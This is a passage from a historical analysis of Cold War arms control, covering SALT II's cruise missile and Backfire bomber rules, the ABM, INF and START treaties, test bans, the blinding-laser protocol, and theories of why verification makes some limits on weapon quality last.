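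The Soviet draft that reached the White House on 29 November counted every air-to-surface missile with a range over 600 kilometres as one delivery vehicle. *Memorandum From Jan Lodal of the National Security Council Staff* warned Kissinger that this would include the cruise missile the United States was developing for its bombers, which would carry 10 to 20 each. At 20 missiles each, 120 bombers would have used up the ceiling of 2,400.

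Ford's notes for a meeting on 2 December, in the Ford Library's *NSC Meeting, 12/2/1974* (1974), again refer only to ballistic missiles. Huisken, who wrote before these records were public, sided with the Soviet Union. He argued that the United States was developing a long-range cruise missile for bombers and had no plans to arm them with ballistic missiles, so the limit made sense only if it covered cruise missiles. The minutes show that the Soviet case was weaker than he thought, because Ford had named the kind of missile he meant. They also make the Americans look careless. Huisken also believed that Soviet resentment over the episode was a major reason SALT II took so long.

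### Trading bombers for missiles

The United States had its own complaint about the Backfire, a new Soviet bomber that the Soviet Union classed as medium-range and therefore outside the ceiling. American officials argued that it could reach the United States, particularly if it refuelled in the air. Lodal noticed that the Soviet draft referred to "heavy" bombers instead of "strategic" ones. He thought this wording would help the United States to include the Backfire, which was large but might have no strategic role, and to exclude its own FB-111, which had a strategic role but was only medium-sized.

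In September 1975 the United States proposed allowing equal numbers of Backfires and cruise missiles above the ceiling, and the Soviet Union refused. Ford's advisers tried to improve the offer on 19 January 1976. The State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the National Security Council* show them discussing 300 to 400 Backfires in exchange for cruise missiles on 50 surface ships, with perhaps 15 launchers per ship, or 750 in total. General George Brown, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, pointed out that a Backfire could carry eight bombs, which gives 2,400 bombs for 300 aircraft. He said he did not know the right ratio.

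The negotiators of 1930 faced a similar problem with heavy and light cruisers, but they knew what the ships were. Kissinger said nobody had "the foggiest idea" what cruise missile programme the navy would have. William Clements, the deputy defence secretary, thought the missiles due to fly that year would be obsolete by 1985 and that nobody could foresee the technology of the 1990s. William Colby, the director of central intelligence, said long-range tests from land would make it hard to tell whether the same missiles were on other launchers.

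Brezhnev proposed a different trade, in which bombers could carry cruise missiles with ranges of up to 2,500 kilometres if each such bomber counted as a MIRVed system. Cruise missiles on land and on ships could not exceed 600 kilometres. In return, he offered to lower the overall ceiling, while leaving the Backfire out. Kissinger appears to have provisionally accepted much of this, but the Pentagon objected, and Ford was facing a challenge from Ronald Reagan for the Republican nomination.

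In February the United States offered to set the hardest questions aside until January 1979. *National Security Council Meeting on SALT* (Scowcroft, 1976) describes an interim deal that would have let both sides test land- and sea-based cruise missiles at ranges up to 2,500 kilometres but deploy only those with ranges up to 600 kilometres. The deal would have kept Backfire production at its current rate. The talks stalled again, but the final agreement also distinguished between testing and deployment.

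The treaty did not include the Backfire. In 1979 the Soviet Union gave the United States an unsigned letter about it, and Carter obtained Brezhnev's oral assurance that production would not exceed 30 a year. At that rate the Soviet Union could have added nearly 200 by the end of 1985. Huisken doubts the aircraft was ever a major threat to the United States and thinks American negotiators pressed the issue mainly for tactical reasons.

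### How far, and how many to a bomber?

In March 1977 Carter first proposed much deeper cuts, which the Soviet Union rejected. In May the two governments agreed to put the less contentious limits in a treaty and the rest in a short-term protocol. Carter then cancelled the B-1 bomber, which left the air-launched cruise missile as the main new weapon for the American bomber force. With a range of 2,500 kilometres, the missile could not have reached 20 to 30 per cent of the targets in the Soviet Union, and the Joint Chiefs asked for a range of 3,500 kilometres.

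American negotiators also wanted to measure the 2,500-kilometre limit in a straight line from the aircraft to the target, because a cruise missile might take a much longer route to avoid defences or stay behind hills. The Pentagon wanted to allow 50 per cent extra for detours, which would have given the missile a real range of 3,750 kilometres, while the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency thought 30 per cent was enough. In September 1978 the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, reportedly told the Americans, "You can fly your cruise missile around the world if you like," and gave up the limit altogether.

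The 600-kilometre threshold remained, and it still needed a definition of range. The treaty defined range as the maximum distance over the ground, including every turn, that a missile could fly "in its standard design mode" before it ran out of fuel. This left some room for argument, because a jet-powered missile designed to fly low can usually go further if it flies higher.

Once a government had tested a cruise missile beyond 600 kilometres, every missile of that type counted as long-range. The MIRV rule worked the same way, but the cruise missile rule was easier to evade because a government could test the engine, guidance and warhead on short flights that ended with fuel still in the tank.

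The two sides had already agreed to count a bomber with long-range cruise missiles once towards the limit of 1,320, but they had not agreed how many missiles it could carry. The Soviet Union wanted a bomber to count again for every 20 missiles. The United States wanted it to count again for every 35, because it was considering airliner-sized aircraft that might carry 60 or more. They settled on an average of 28 per bomber. Existing bombers such as the B-52 could carry no more than 20 each, but a larger aircraft could carry 36 if it was balanced by a B-52 carrying 20.

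SALT II counted a B-52 with 20 cruise missiles as one place in the total of 1,320, the same as a Minuteman III with three warheads. Only 1,200 of those places could go to MIRVed missiles, so each side could have 120 bombers with cruise missiles without giving up any MIRVed missiles. At 28 each, those bombers could carry 3,360 cruise missiles, close to the 3,400 that the United States planned to build. This counting rule gave both sides a strong reason to fill the 120 places, and Huisken argues that it virtually guaranteed a new generation of Soviet bombers. Kissinger had predicted in 1974 that the Soviet Union would probably give up its bombers.

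### Ships, trucks and allies

The protocol, whose text CVCE has published, barred both countries until 31 December 1981 from deploying cruise missiles with ranges over 600 kilometres on land or at sea. They could still test such missiles as long as each had only one target.

The United States had refused a similar Soviet offer on MIRVs in 1970, but this time it gave up very little by accepting the ban on deployment. Officials argued that the cruise missiles would not be ready before the protocol expired.

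America's European allies were more worried about what would follow the temporary limit on ground-launched cruise missiles. In 1977 the Soviet Union had begun deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads that could reach all of western Europe. Many NATO officials saw ground-launched cruise missiles as an inexpensive answer to it, and they feared that the limit would become permanent. The Soviet Union wanted the treaty to ban the transfer of cruise missile technology. Huisken thinks it mainly feared that West Germany might build a conventional cruise missile and later obtain a nuclear warhead for it. The negotiators settled for a general promise not to get around the treaty through other states.

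Conventionally armed cruise missiles were a difficulty for the United States too. Schlesinger had opposed concessions in 1975 because he expected cruise missiles to be important in conventional war. In 1977 American negotiators proposed a definition that would eventually have let aircraft other than heavy bombers carry conventional cruise missiles without counting toward the treaty's limits. They dropped the proposal in December 1978, just after learning that the Soviet Union was testing a cruise missile from the Backfire bomber. If conventional missiles had been exempt, Backfires could have carried nuclear ones disguised as conventional.

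The treaty therefore treated all long-range cruise missiles alike, whatever their warheads. That closed the loophole but also somewhat limited conventional forces. The US Navy wanted an anti-ship missile with a range of 400 nautical miles (about 740 kilometres), and the protocol would have kept it off ships even with a conventional warhead.

### Differences that a satellite could see

Aircraft were easier to deal with than missiles because satellites could photograph aircraft on the ground. The negotiators devised a test called "functionally related observable differences". A country could exempt an aircraft that resembled a heavy bomber only if the aircraft had a visible feature showing that it could not do a heavy bomber's job. The feature had to affect what the aircraft could do, so the lack of a bomb bay might qualify but a coat of paint would not. The Soviet Union used 31 Myasishchev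 bombers as tankers and agreed to give them such features within six months of the treaty's entry into force.

The test had exceptions from the start. Existing heavy bombers without cruise missiles only had to look different from those with them, even if the difference had no effect on what the aircraft could do. Such a difference showed which bombers a government had declared as cruise missile carriers, but not whether the others could carry the missiles too. The Soviet Tu-142, an anti-submarine aircraft closely related to the Tu-95 bomber, was exempt by name.

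Short-range cruise missiles also had to look different from long-range ones to be exempt from the limits, but a visible difference helps little when the missile is inside a submarine or a closed container. Satellites could not see whether a warhead was nuclear, either.

The SS-20 ballistic missile raised similar doubts because it was essentially an SS-16 ICBM without its third stage. The Soviet Union promised not to produce the SS-16, including that stage, but critics replied that the Soviets could build and hide the stages, then convert SS-20s within hours.

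### After the signing

SALT II never entered into force. Ratification needed a two-thirds vote in the Senate, which was in doubt well before the treaty was signed, and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 ended any immediate prospect of it. Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)* notes that President Carter and later President Reagan agreed to comply as long as the Soviet Union did. Brezhnev made a similar statement.

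That arrangement continued after the treaty's expiry date of 31 December 1985. In May 1986 Reagan announced that the United States would no longer be bound by the limits. It exceeded them on 28 November, when the Air Force put its 131st B-52 equipped for cruise missiles into service. The counting rule for bombers was clear enough that outsiders could trace the breach to a single aircraft.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 dealt with ground-launched cruise missiles more simply. It banned all those with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, nuclear or conventional, so inspectors did not have to tell the warheads apart.

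Sea-launched cruise missiles stayed outside the main treaties. Alongside START in 1991, the two governments promised to declare each year how many nuclear-armed ones with ranges over 600 kilometres they planned to deploy, and to deploy no more than 880. The promise was political and came without inspections. A few months later President George H. W. Bush ordered the navy's nuclear cruise missiles ashore without waiting for a treaty. New START set no limit on sea-launched cruise missiles, and it counted each heavy bomber as one weapon, however many it could carry. *Overselling and Underperforming* (Trachtenberg 2021) lists this counting rule among the reasons critics gave for doubting the treaty's cap of 1,550.

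## Which limits on weapon quality have held, and why?

The superpowers observed SALT II's rules on missile types for about seven years without ratifying them. Several other limits on quality lasted much longer.

| Agreement | What it limited | How the parties checked | How long it held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban, 1963 | Nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water | National technical means | Since 1963 |
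| ABM Treaty, 1972 | Missile defences, including some kinds that did not yet exist | National technical means | 30 years, until 2002 |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | All ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500–5,500 km | Inspections until 2001, then national technical means | Until 2019, with Russian breaches before the end |
| START I, 1991 | Warheads attributed to each type of missile | National technical means and inspections | Its full term, 1994–2009 |
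| START II, 1993 | All MIRVs on land-based missiles | Inspections | Never in force |
| Blinding laser protocol, 1995 | Lasers designed to blind people permanently | No inspections | Since 1998 |

### Missile defences that did not exist yet

Nixon and Brezhnev signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty on the same day in 1972 as the SALT I freeze. The treaty let each country defend two areas, with up to 100 interceptors at each. A 1974 protocol cut this to one area, and Congress soon closed the American site.

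The main limits on quality were in Article V of the ABM Treaty (text from the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library). It barred both sides from developing, testing or deploying missile defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on vehicles. It also barred launchers that could fire several interceptors at once or reload quickly. A commentary on the Danish website Fredsakademiet says the ban also covered interceptors with more than one independently guided warhead. The two governments agreed to this ban on the same day that they left MIRVs on offensive missiles unlimited.

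Burr's documents show American officials arguing in 1971 over weapons nobody had built. Graham Parsons, a diplomat on the SALT delegation, admitted that laser weapons sounded like "Buck Rogers", but he sympathised with Pentagon colleagues who thought it unwise to block new technology. Gerard Smith wanted the treaty to cover every conceivable defence. The Joint Chiefs opposed him, while David Packard, the deputy defence secretary, supported restrictions. Kissinger wanted to put off the question because such weapons would not matter until the 1980s. Nixon mostly sided with Smith but kept the right to research fixed, land-based lasers. He also told the delegation not to discuss future systems in detail, to avoid drawing attention to American interest in them.

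Smith told Semenov that the treaty had to define missile defence as a whole, or the two sides might find that they had limited only launchers, interceptors and radars and left a new kind of defence unrestricted. The final text defined an ABM system as one that counters strategic missiles in flight, "currently consisting of" those three components. According to a summary by NTI, an American nuclear security organisation, an additional statement committed the two sides to discuss specific limits on future systems.

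In the mid-1980s the Reagan administration wanted to develop defences in space. Its lawyers argued that Article V of the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty covered only the technology of that time, so newer kinds could be developed and tested. Several people who had negotiated the treaty rejected this reading, and the Clinton administration dropped it. The clearest breach was a large radar that the Soviet Union built at Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, where the treaty did not allow one. A radar of that size takes years to build, and American satellites could photograph it. Perkovich notes in *No Losers* that the Soviet Union later corrected the violation.

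Neither side gave up much in the 1972 ABM Treaty. The CIA had concluded in 1970 that Moscow was scaling back its missile defences, probably because it knew that a determined attack would overwhelm them. In January 1971 Kissinger's staff estimated that, against the worst threat they could foresee for 1979, four Safeguard sites would save only about ten more Minuteman missiles than no defence at all. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer, 2018) argues that the Nixon administration used the treaty to pursue disarmament, stability and advantage over the Soviet Union at the same time.

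The ABM Treaty had no end date, but either side could leave on six months' notice if "extraordinary events" threatened its supreme interests, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Withdrawal From the ABM Treaty*. President George W. Bush gave notice in December 2001. When the withdrawal took effect the following June, he justified it by citing the threat from terrorists and rogue states (Bush 2002, *Statement on Formal Withdrawal From the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty*). Russia had been complying with the treaty, according to Perkovich. *U.S. Withdraws From ABM Treaty; Global Response Muted* (Boese 2002) reports little protest.

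### Explosions as an input to design

Engineers use nuclear tests to find out whether a new warhead works, so a test ban makes better warheads harder to develop. The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty banned all tests except those underground, and testing moved there. The United States carried out more than half of all its nuclear tests after signing the treaty, and it used underground tests to develop the small warheads for its Minuteman III and Poseidon missiles.

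In 1974 the superpowers agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. This was only slightly below the 170 kilotons of a Minuteman III warhead, and better guidance was already reducing the need for large warheads, so the limit restricted a kind of improvement that designers were losing interest in. Seismometers could estimate the size of a distant explosion only roughly, and in the 1980s the Reagan administration said the Soviet Union had probably exceeded the limit. In 1988 each side let the other measure one of its tests on site.

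The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions. It has never entered into force, partly because the US Senate rejected it in 1999. Even so, only North Korea carried out announced tests between 1999 and 2024. American laboratories turned to computer simulation and to experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion. These can keep old warheads reliable, but designers are reluctant to depend on a radically new one without a test. A test ban does not restrict missiles, guidance or fuzes, so a country can still make an old warhead more accurate.

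### Removing a whole class of missiles

In 1981 Richard Perle, a Pentagon official, persuaded Reagan to propose that both superpowers give up all their intermediate-range missiles. Perkovich treats this as a case of an administration appearing to seek arms control so that Congress would pay for new weapons. Six years later, Mikhail Gorbachev unexpectedly agreed. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, the two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991. After that, a single banned missile would prove a breach, so neither country had to keep a running count.

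Satellites could not do all the checking, because these missiles were small, rode on vehicles and could move at night. In the first round of talks, the United States proposed inspections at any time and place. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, found that American officials eventually decided they could not accept their own proposal, because Soviet inspectors might learn about stealth technology, radar and industrial methods. The second American proposal asked for access to only one missile factory, where a sensor would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of other missiles.

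Inspectors had a similar problem with missiles in the field, because the banned SS-20 and the permitted SS-25 looked the same from outside, according to Fujimoto and Benz (2026) in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*. But the two missiles carried different warheads, so inspectors could tell them apart by measuring the neutrons each gave off.

Soviet politics changed too. Gorbachev's colleagues concluded that their military was resisting inspection mainly to hide waste and incompetence, and that inspectors would learn little of use in a war. In a later book, Vaynman argues more generally that uncertainty from domestic political change can make arms control possible (summarised in New Books Network, 2026).

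Inspections under the INF Treaty stopped on schedule in 2001. Russia later deployed a ground-launched cruise missile with a range the treaty banned, and the treaty collapsed in 2019. Perkovich suggests that Russia may have come to see the treaty as unfavourable. China and several other countries near Russia had missiles of this class, and the treaty did not bind them.

### Counting the warheads on each missile

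START I capped each side at 6,000 warheads, but its counting rules left some out. Each deployed missile counted as carrying an agreed number for its type, ten for an SS-18 and three for a Minuteman III, fewer than the Minuteman had been tested to carry. Each side could make up to ten random inspections a year to check these loads. The treaty also banned most encryption of flight-test data and required the two sides to exchange recordings, which settled a dispute left over from SALT II.

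START I's counting rules were more lenient for bombers. Each of the first 150 American bombers with long-range cruise missiles counted as ten warheads but could carry twenty. The treaty also cut the number of SS-18s by half and the total throw-weight of Soviet missiles by nearly half.

START II, signed in January 1993, would have banned MIRVs on all land-based missiles. It was the most direct attempt to undo the danger to silos that MIRVs had created, but the burden was unequal because Russia kept most of its warheads on land, while the United States kept most of its warheads on submarines, where MIRVs remained legal. Russia's parliament did not approve the treaty until 2000, and only on condition that the United States stayed in the ABM Treaty. Documents in the Acronym Institute's *US Withdrawal from ABM Treaty/Russia Withdrawal from START II, June 13/14* (2002) show that Russia announced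 its withdrawal from START II the day after the American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty took effect. The United States still reduced its ICBMs to one warhead each, but Russia went on building land-based missiles with several warheads each.

New START limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads and counted the actual number on each missile. It did not cap throw-weight, and each country could distribute its warheads as it liked. The two governments extended it in 2021 for five years without conditions, according to CSBA's *Future of Arms Control In Its Past*. It expired in February 2026, and Wan, Tefera and colleagues see no successor in sight (*What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, 2026).

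### Lasers meant to blind

In 1995 governments added a protocol on lasers to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty on weapons that cause excessive or indiscriminate harm. The protocol bans the use and transfer of lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness to the naked eye. A Chinese company had already offered such a weapon for sale that year, but no army depended on it.

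Lamberth and Scharre point out that the laser protocol does not limit a laser's power or other characteristics. The ban depends on what the designer intended, so the drafters did not have to predict how lasers would improve. The 1899 declaration on gas also depended on a weapon's purpose, but it covered only projectiles, whereas the laser protocol applies no matter how the beam is delivered.

The protocol on blinding laser weapons is hard to verify because it depends on intent, and the same laser might measure distances, disable a camera or damage an eye. It also exempts blindness caused incidentally by legitimate uses of lasers. The protocol has worked so far largely because armies have an alternative. Scharre and Lamberth's *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (CNAS, 2022) notes that they may still use "dazzlers", which blind an enemy temporarily but for long enough to be useful.

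### Was checking the obstacle?

Coe and Vaynman try to explain why arms control agreements are rare, even though racing costs both sides money and some agreement should leave both better off. They argue that a state could address fears of cheating by letting inspectors in, but the access that proves compliance may also show a rival where to attack.

Their model gives a condition for a deal without inspections. Leaving out the discounting of future payoffs, a state will keep its promise not to arm if

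[λ + τ(1 − λ)] · S ≥ λ · G − k

Suppose the two sides save S = 2 by having a deal, a cheater gains G = 10 by arming successfully, and each attempt costs k = 0.1. If secret arming has a 5 per cent chance of succeeding in a given period (λ), the rival has to detect about 16 per cent of the attempts that have not yet succeeded (τ). If λ rises to 15 per cent, τ has to be about 65 per cent. Weapons that take a long time to build are therefore much easier to limit.

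The interwar powers limited large warships but reached no agreement on armies or air forces. The British Admiralty wrote in 1932 that nobody needed inspectors to establish the number of ships or the size of their guns. Espionage could miss a small excess in tonnage, but a large one would be noticed. Armies and air forces were different because a country could quickly call up reservists or convert aircraft factories. Inspection could have helped, but the Admiralty feared it would reveal dangerously low stocks of war material, and American officials worried about what the Japanese might learn of defences in the Philippines.

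The INF Treaty fits too, since the two sides agreed once they had found inspections that revealed less. MIRVs do not fit, because both governments could have monitored a ban on flight tests from outside, which should have made a deal possible in 1969 or 1970. Coe and Vaynman argue that even a government that wants superiority should prefer to get it as cheaply as possible, but a ban would have denied the United States the lead in warheads it wanted from MIRVs.

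Vaynman and Volpe (2023) ask in *Dual Use Deception* what makes some technologies harder to inspect than others. They sort 24 weapons technologies by how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use and by how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Best prospects, as with ICBMs after 1970 | Deals with little or restricted inspection, as with warships |
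| **Hard to tell apart** | Deals with intrusive inspection, as with nuclear fuel plants | A "dead zone" with almost no workable deals, as with cyber weapons |

Anti-satellite weapons fall in a dead zone for arms control, where a ban is hard to verify and inspections could reveal military secrets. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated over these weapons three times between 1978 and 1989. Soviet delegates wanted a ban to cover the American Space Shuttle, because a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that a comprehensive ban was impossible to verify and that inspections could expose sensitive military information. Vaynman and Volpe place AI in the same dead zone.

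The two theories explain the success of SALT I differently. The United States proposed a missile freeze in 1964 but failed to get one. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites for the later agreement. Vaynman and Volpe say that missiles had become easier to tell apart from space rockets, because missiles moved into silos while space rockets grew larger and stayed on open launch pads. Both changes helped, but the Soviet Union was also far behind in 1964 and close to parity by 1972, which alone could explain why it changed its mind.

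The history of nuclear testing supports Vaynman and Volpe's argument. The Soviet Union used nuclear explosions for engineering work, and these looked much like weapon tests from outside. In 1976 the superpowers therefore applied the 150-kilotonne limit to peaceful explosions as well.

Their categories are less helpful for cruise missiles, which they class as highly distinguishable because no civilian object looks like one. In SALT II, the difficulty was telling nuclear cruise missiles from conventional ones, and long-range from short-range. MIRVs presented the same difficulty. Limits on quality often depend on differences between two versions of the same weapon, which the theory was not designed to address.

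### Did states give up only what they did not need?

Scharre and Lamberth put more weight on whether governments want a limit. They argue that states weigh a weapon's military value against its horribleness, which includes unnecessary suffering, harm to civilians and the danger of starting a war. If states want a limit, its success depends on clear rules, the ability to comply and verify compliance, and the number of countries that have to agree.

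CNAS argues that governments have banned gas but kept nuclear weapons, which are far more horrible, because nuclear weapons are uniquely powerful. Military value does not fully explain which weapons are banned, since gas is also useful for forcing an enemy to fight in masks. CNAS also concedes that it is hard to say why blinding a soldier with a laser is worse than killing him with a bullet.

This account explains the laser ban and the 1899 declaration on expanding bullets better than the theories about monitoring do, since neither had inspections or much needed them. The account also helps explain a finding by Wan and colleagues, who compared 128 arms control agreements from 1817 to 2021 and found that nearly 40 per cent had no oversight of any kind. They regard such agreements as fragile, but a ban on a weapon few armies want can survive without oversight.

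The theory does not easily explain the limits on battleships, the SS-18 and the missiles that the INF Treaty eliminated, because their owners valued all of these weapons. Scharre and Lamberth can answer that these agreements involved few countries and that each side feared what the other would do without a limit. But the theory includes so many factors that it can explain almost any result after the fact.

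Military value also depends partly on what governments believe. Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, traces the ABM Treaty to American scientists and strategists whose ideas about arms control spread first to their own government and then to the Soviet Union. This helps explain why Soviet leaders, who had once favoured missile defence, accepted strict limits on it. They also had a technical reason, since the Moscow system could not stop a large attack.

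### What the lasting limits had in common

Most of the limits that lasted applied to things outsiders could detect. Nuclear explosions shake the ground, missiles transmit signals in flight, and missile defences need huge radars. Flight tests could not show how many warheads an individual missile carried, so START I added random inspections to check. The ban on blinding lasers is the main exception.

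Banning a whole class of weapons also helped. Inspectors could treat any INF missile as a violation, and the ABM Treaty's ban on mobile defences avoided arguments about how capable a mobile defence might be. When a treaty limited a single measurement, designers could work around it, as they did with the 10,000-ton cruiser and the 6.1-inch gun. But class bans still left out whatever fell outside the class. The INF Treaty did not restrict missiles on ships and aircraft, and the 1963 test ban moved testing underground. START II banned a clearly defined class but never took effect.

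Acting early made agreement easier, because no armed service had to give up a weapon it relied on. Lamberth and Scharre list the bans on nuclear weapons in space, nuclear weapons on the seabed, and blinding lasers as early successes. Early bans did not always work, however. The 1899 ban on dropping explosives from balloons came before the bomber and did not stop it. Limits did not have to come early, either, since the Washington treaty and the INF Treaty both got rid of weapons already in service.

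Low military value seems to have mattered most to whether a limit held when verification was weakest. Governments gave up valuable weapons only in exchange for similar restraint by a rival, and they wanted reliable evidence of that restraint. START I lasted its full fifteen years on those terms, and the INF Treaty lasted about thirty. Such bargains were still vulnerable to changes in what either side wanted. For example, a missile defence that could not stop thousands of Soviet warheads looked more useful to Washington in 2001, when it feared an attack by a handful of missiles from North Korea.

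## Did the treaties leave the rivals safer than an unlimited race?

A treaty can last for years without making anyone safer, or gain useful time before it collapses. Judging its effect means guessing what the rivals would have built without it and taking some view of what causes wars. In *The Purposes of Arms Control*, the historian John Maurer sorts supporters of arms control into three groups by what they think causes wars.

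| Purpose | Supposed cause of war | What a treaty should do | Main objections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disarmament | Arms makers, armed services and the attitudes they encourage | Shrink arsenals and weaken the interests behind them | Disarming may weaken deterrence, and political conflict may be what creates arms industries |
| Stability | Weapons that reward whoever strikes first | Limit those weapons and leave safer ones alone | Few weapons are purely offensive or defensive |
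| Advantage | Aggressive states | Keep peaceful states ahead | Scholars disagree about which states are aggressive and how much a military lead deters them |

The ABM Treaty of 1972 served all three purposes at different times. Gerard Smith wanted it for stability. Melvin Laird and his deputy, David Packard, first wanted to build all twelve planned Safeguard sites. By the autumn of 1969 they had concluded that Congress would not pay for them, so they proposed limiting the Soviet Union to whatever Congress would fund. When the Senate seemed more generous in 1970, they asked for four American sites to one Soviet site. They did not get this, but the treaty let the United States continue research and included the withdrawal clause that like-minded officials had insisted on. In the 1980s, disarmament campaigners also supported the treaty because they thought deep cuts in missiles required strict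 limits on defences. Maurer argues that the treaty ended once those who had wanted an American advantage decided that the technology was ready.

### Counting launchers while warheads multiplied

Thomas Schelling judged the treaties by stability. Arms Control Wonk's *What Went Wrong with Arms Control?* (2013) quotes his essay from the winter 1985–86 issue of Foreign Affairs. Schelling called the ABM Treaty "the end point of successful arms control" and described the talks on offensive weapons as "mostly mindless". He complained that negotiators cared only about the number of weapons and no longer about their character. He saw no convincing reason to prefer smaller numbers, except to save money. He wanted each side to have weapons that could survive an attack but could not destroy the other side's forces in a first strike.

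The SALT I freeze supports his complaint, because it capped the number of targets for a first strike while MIRVs multiplied the warheads that could hit them. The Soviet Union had at most about one and a half ICBMs for each American silo when the freeze began, and about six ICBM warheads for each by 1985. Cameron (2025) notes in *Negotiating Primacy* that Schelling recognised this effect. Henry Kissinger, who had negotiated the freeze, made a similar criticism in *Time* in 1983, writing that SALT had limited delivery vehicles just as missiles were becoming more accurate and carrying more warheads.

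But the freeze could have made American missiles more vulnerable only if the United States would otherwise have built more silos or mobile missiles. It had already capped its ICBM force without a treaty, and SALT I did not ban mobile missiles. The freeze therefore probably made little difference to how many targets the Soviet Union faced.

Schelling's broader argument assumes that negotiators could have limited the dangerous features instead. This is plausible for MIRVs, because each side could have monitored a ban on flight tests. Accuracy would have been much harder to limit, because American intelligence could not judge it reliably. Schelling gave the later talks too little credit, since SALT II capped the number of warheads on each existing type of ICBM.

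In his Arms Control Wonk article, Michael Krepon agreed with Schelling that weapons designed to destroy an opponent's missiles are dangerous. He still thought the number of weapons was important, partly because falling totals help sustain the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries have given up nuclear weapons.

### What the allies needed to believe

Governments wanted more than stability. Cameron argues that the agreements of 1963 to 1972 helped the superpowers manage three political dangers: the dispute over Germany, the spread of nuclear weapons, and growing discontent with the Cold War among their citizens and allies. The 1963 test ban, for example, rested on an unwritten bargain that the Soviet Union would leave West Berlin alone and West Germany would stay without nuclear weapons while American troops remained there to protect it.

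Cameron sees continued improvement of American weapons as part of what it took to secure such bargains. Robert McNamara told the Senate that the test ban could increase the American lead, because the United States was better at underground testing, which the ban still allowed. After SALT I, the Nixon administration pressed ahead with a new ICBM, a new submarine missile and a new bomber, partly to satisfy conservatives and the Pentagon. It also had to reassure the allies. "We told [the allies] we were qualitatively superior," said Seymour Weiss, a State Department official, who thought the government could not then call that superiority unimportant.

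The record on the spread of nuclear weapons fits this account. McNamara named eight countries that might soon build nuclear weapons. China, India, South Africa and, without admitting it, Israel went on to do so. West Germany, Japan, Australia and Sweden did not, and all but Sweden were American allies.

That does not show which part of the American commitment persuaded them. Cameron is right about the weapons only if some allies would have reconsidered had the United States stopped improving its missiles but kept its troops in place. Historians still dispute whether West German leaders seriously wanted a bomb. Nixon himself doubted the American guarantee, remarking a few weeks before he signed SALT I that "No president could risk New York to save Tel Aviv or Bonn." Cameron answers that technical superiority may have been more valuable as a symbol than in war. But if superiority could reassure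 allies without being militarily useful, something cheaper might have reassured them too.

Cameron also points out that the Soviet Union did not use its new nuclear parity to start another crisis over Berlin. It signed an agreement on the city in 1971, before SALT I. The launcher freeze therefore cannot have caused that agreement, though the continuing talks may have helped.

### Diversion as the aim

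Maurer's *The Forgotten Side of Arms Control* (2018) argues that American officials sought equal limits on numbers to shift the arms race into technology, where they expected to win. Brendan Green makes a related case in *The Revolution that Failed* (2020). Huntington had recommended capping numbers and letting scientists compete to make war less likely. Laird wanted much the same arrangement, but to keep the United States ahead. He told Nixon that under SALT I the United States could cheaply make Minuteman more accurate, because "we have the technological capability that far outstrips the Soviet Union".

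Maurer finds the same approach in later treaties. The INF Treaty banned missiles of a certain range on land but allowed them on ships and aircraft, where the United States was stronger. *Negotiating Primacy* adds that in the START talks the Soviet Union first wanted to ban long-range sea-launched cruise missiles, and the United States refused to limit them. Frank Carlucci, the defence secretary, said privately that the Soviets were trying to restrict these missiles because they could not compete in the technology.

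American officials also proposed banning mobile ICBMs, though they admitted among themselves that these were more likely than silo-based missiles to survive an attack. That made mobile missiles desirable by Schelling's standard, but the officials objected that the United States had no effective way to target them. The United States eventually accepted mobile missiles, with limits on their number and movement.

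START I's lenient rules for bombers also helped the United States. An internal Soviet analysis estimated that the United States could deploy more than 8,300 warheads and the Soviet Union about 7,400, although the treaty nominally limited each side to 6,000.

The results of SALT I are less impressive. Maurer concedes that the Soviet Union's larger missiles offset American improvements for a time. He also assumes that without a treaty the Soviet Union would have responded to better American missiles by building many more of its own. Podvig's evidence that Soviet planners had set their own target for warheads gives some reason to doubt this.

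The case for START I is better, but the treaty came when the Soviet economy was failing and Mikhail Gorbachev wanted Western financial help. He also thought small nuclear advantages meant little as long as each side could destroy the other. He knew the bargain was uneven and complained that "American concessions are just sunflower seeds".

An American advantage did not necessarily make the United States safer, let alone both sides. The Soviet Union kept most of its warheads in silos, so more accurate American missiles gave Soviet leaders a stronger reason to fire early in a crisis. START I reduced that danger by allowing mobile missiles, one of the few points on which Soviet negotiators largely got their way.

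### Impossible or unnecessary?

The strategist Colin Gray thought arms control could do little for anyone's safety. In Sibylle Bauer's summary of his paradox, arms control is impossible when states need it and unnecessary when they can have it. In a 1982 essay included in his posthumous collection *On Deterrence, Defense and Arms Control* (Gray 2026), he argued that states arm because of political quarrels, some of which lead to war, so arms races and wars will sometimes occur together even if neither causes the other. He also argued that Soviet weapons programmes followed five-year plans and bureaucratic habit, and responded more to the general level of American military effort than to any one major weapon. If so, the United States would get little Soviet restraint in return for giving up a single weapon.

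The failure at The Hague in 1899 fits the first half of Gray's paradox, that rivals who need arms control can't agree to it. So does Hall's finding that naval agreements succeeded in 1922 and 1930 among powers that had no serious conflict, and failed among powers that did. The evidence is weaker for the second half, that rivals who can agree don't need to. Britain and the United States were not about to fight in 1921, but they were building against each other at great expense. The superpowers agreed to the test ban less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis. Gray's defenders could answer that relations had already improved enough by then, but if they treat every successful agreement as proof of good enough relations, no treaty could count as evidence against him.

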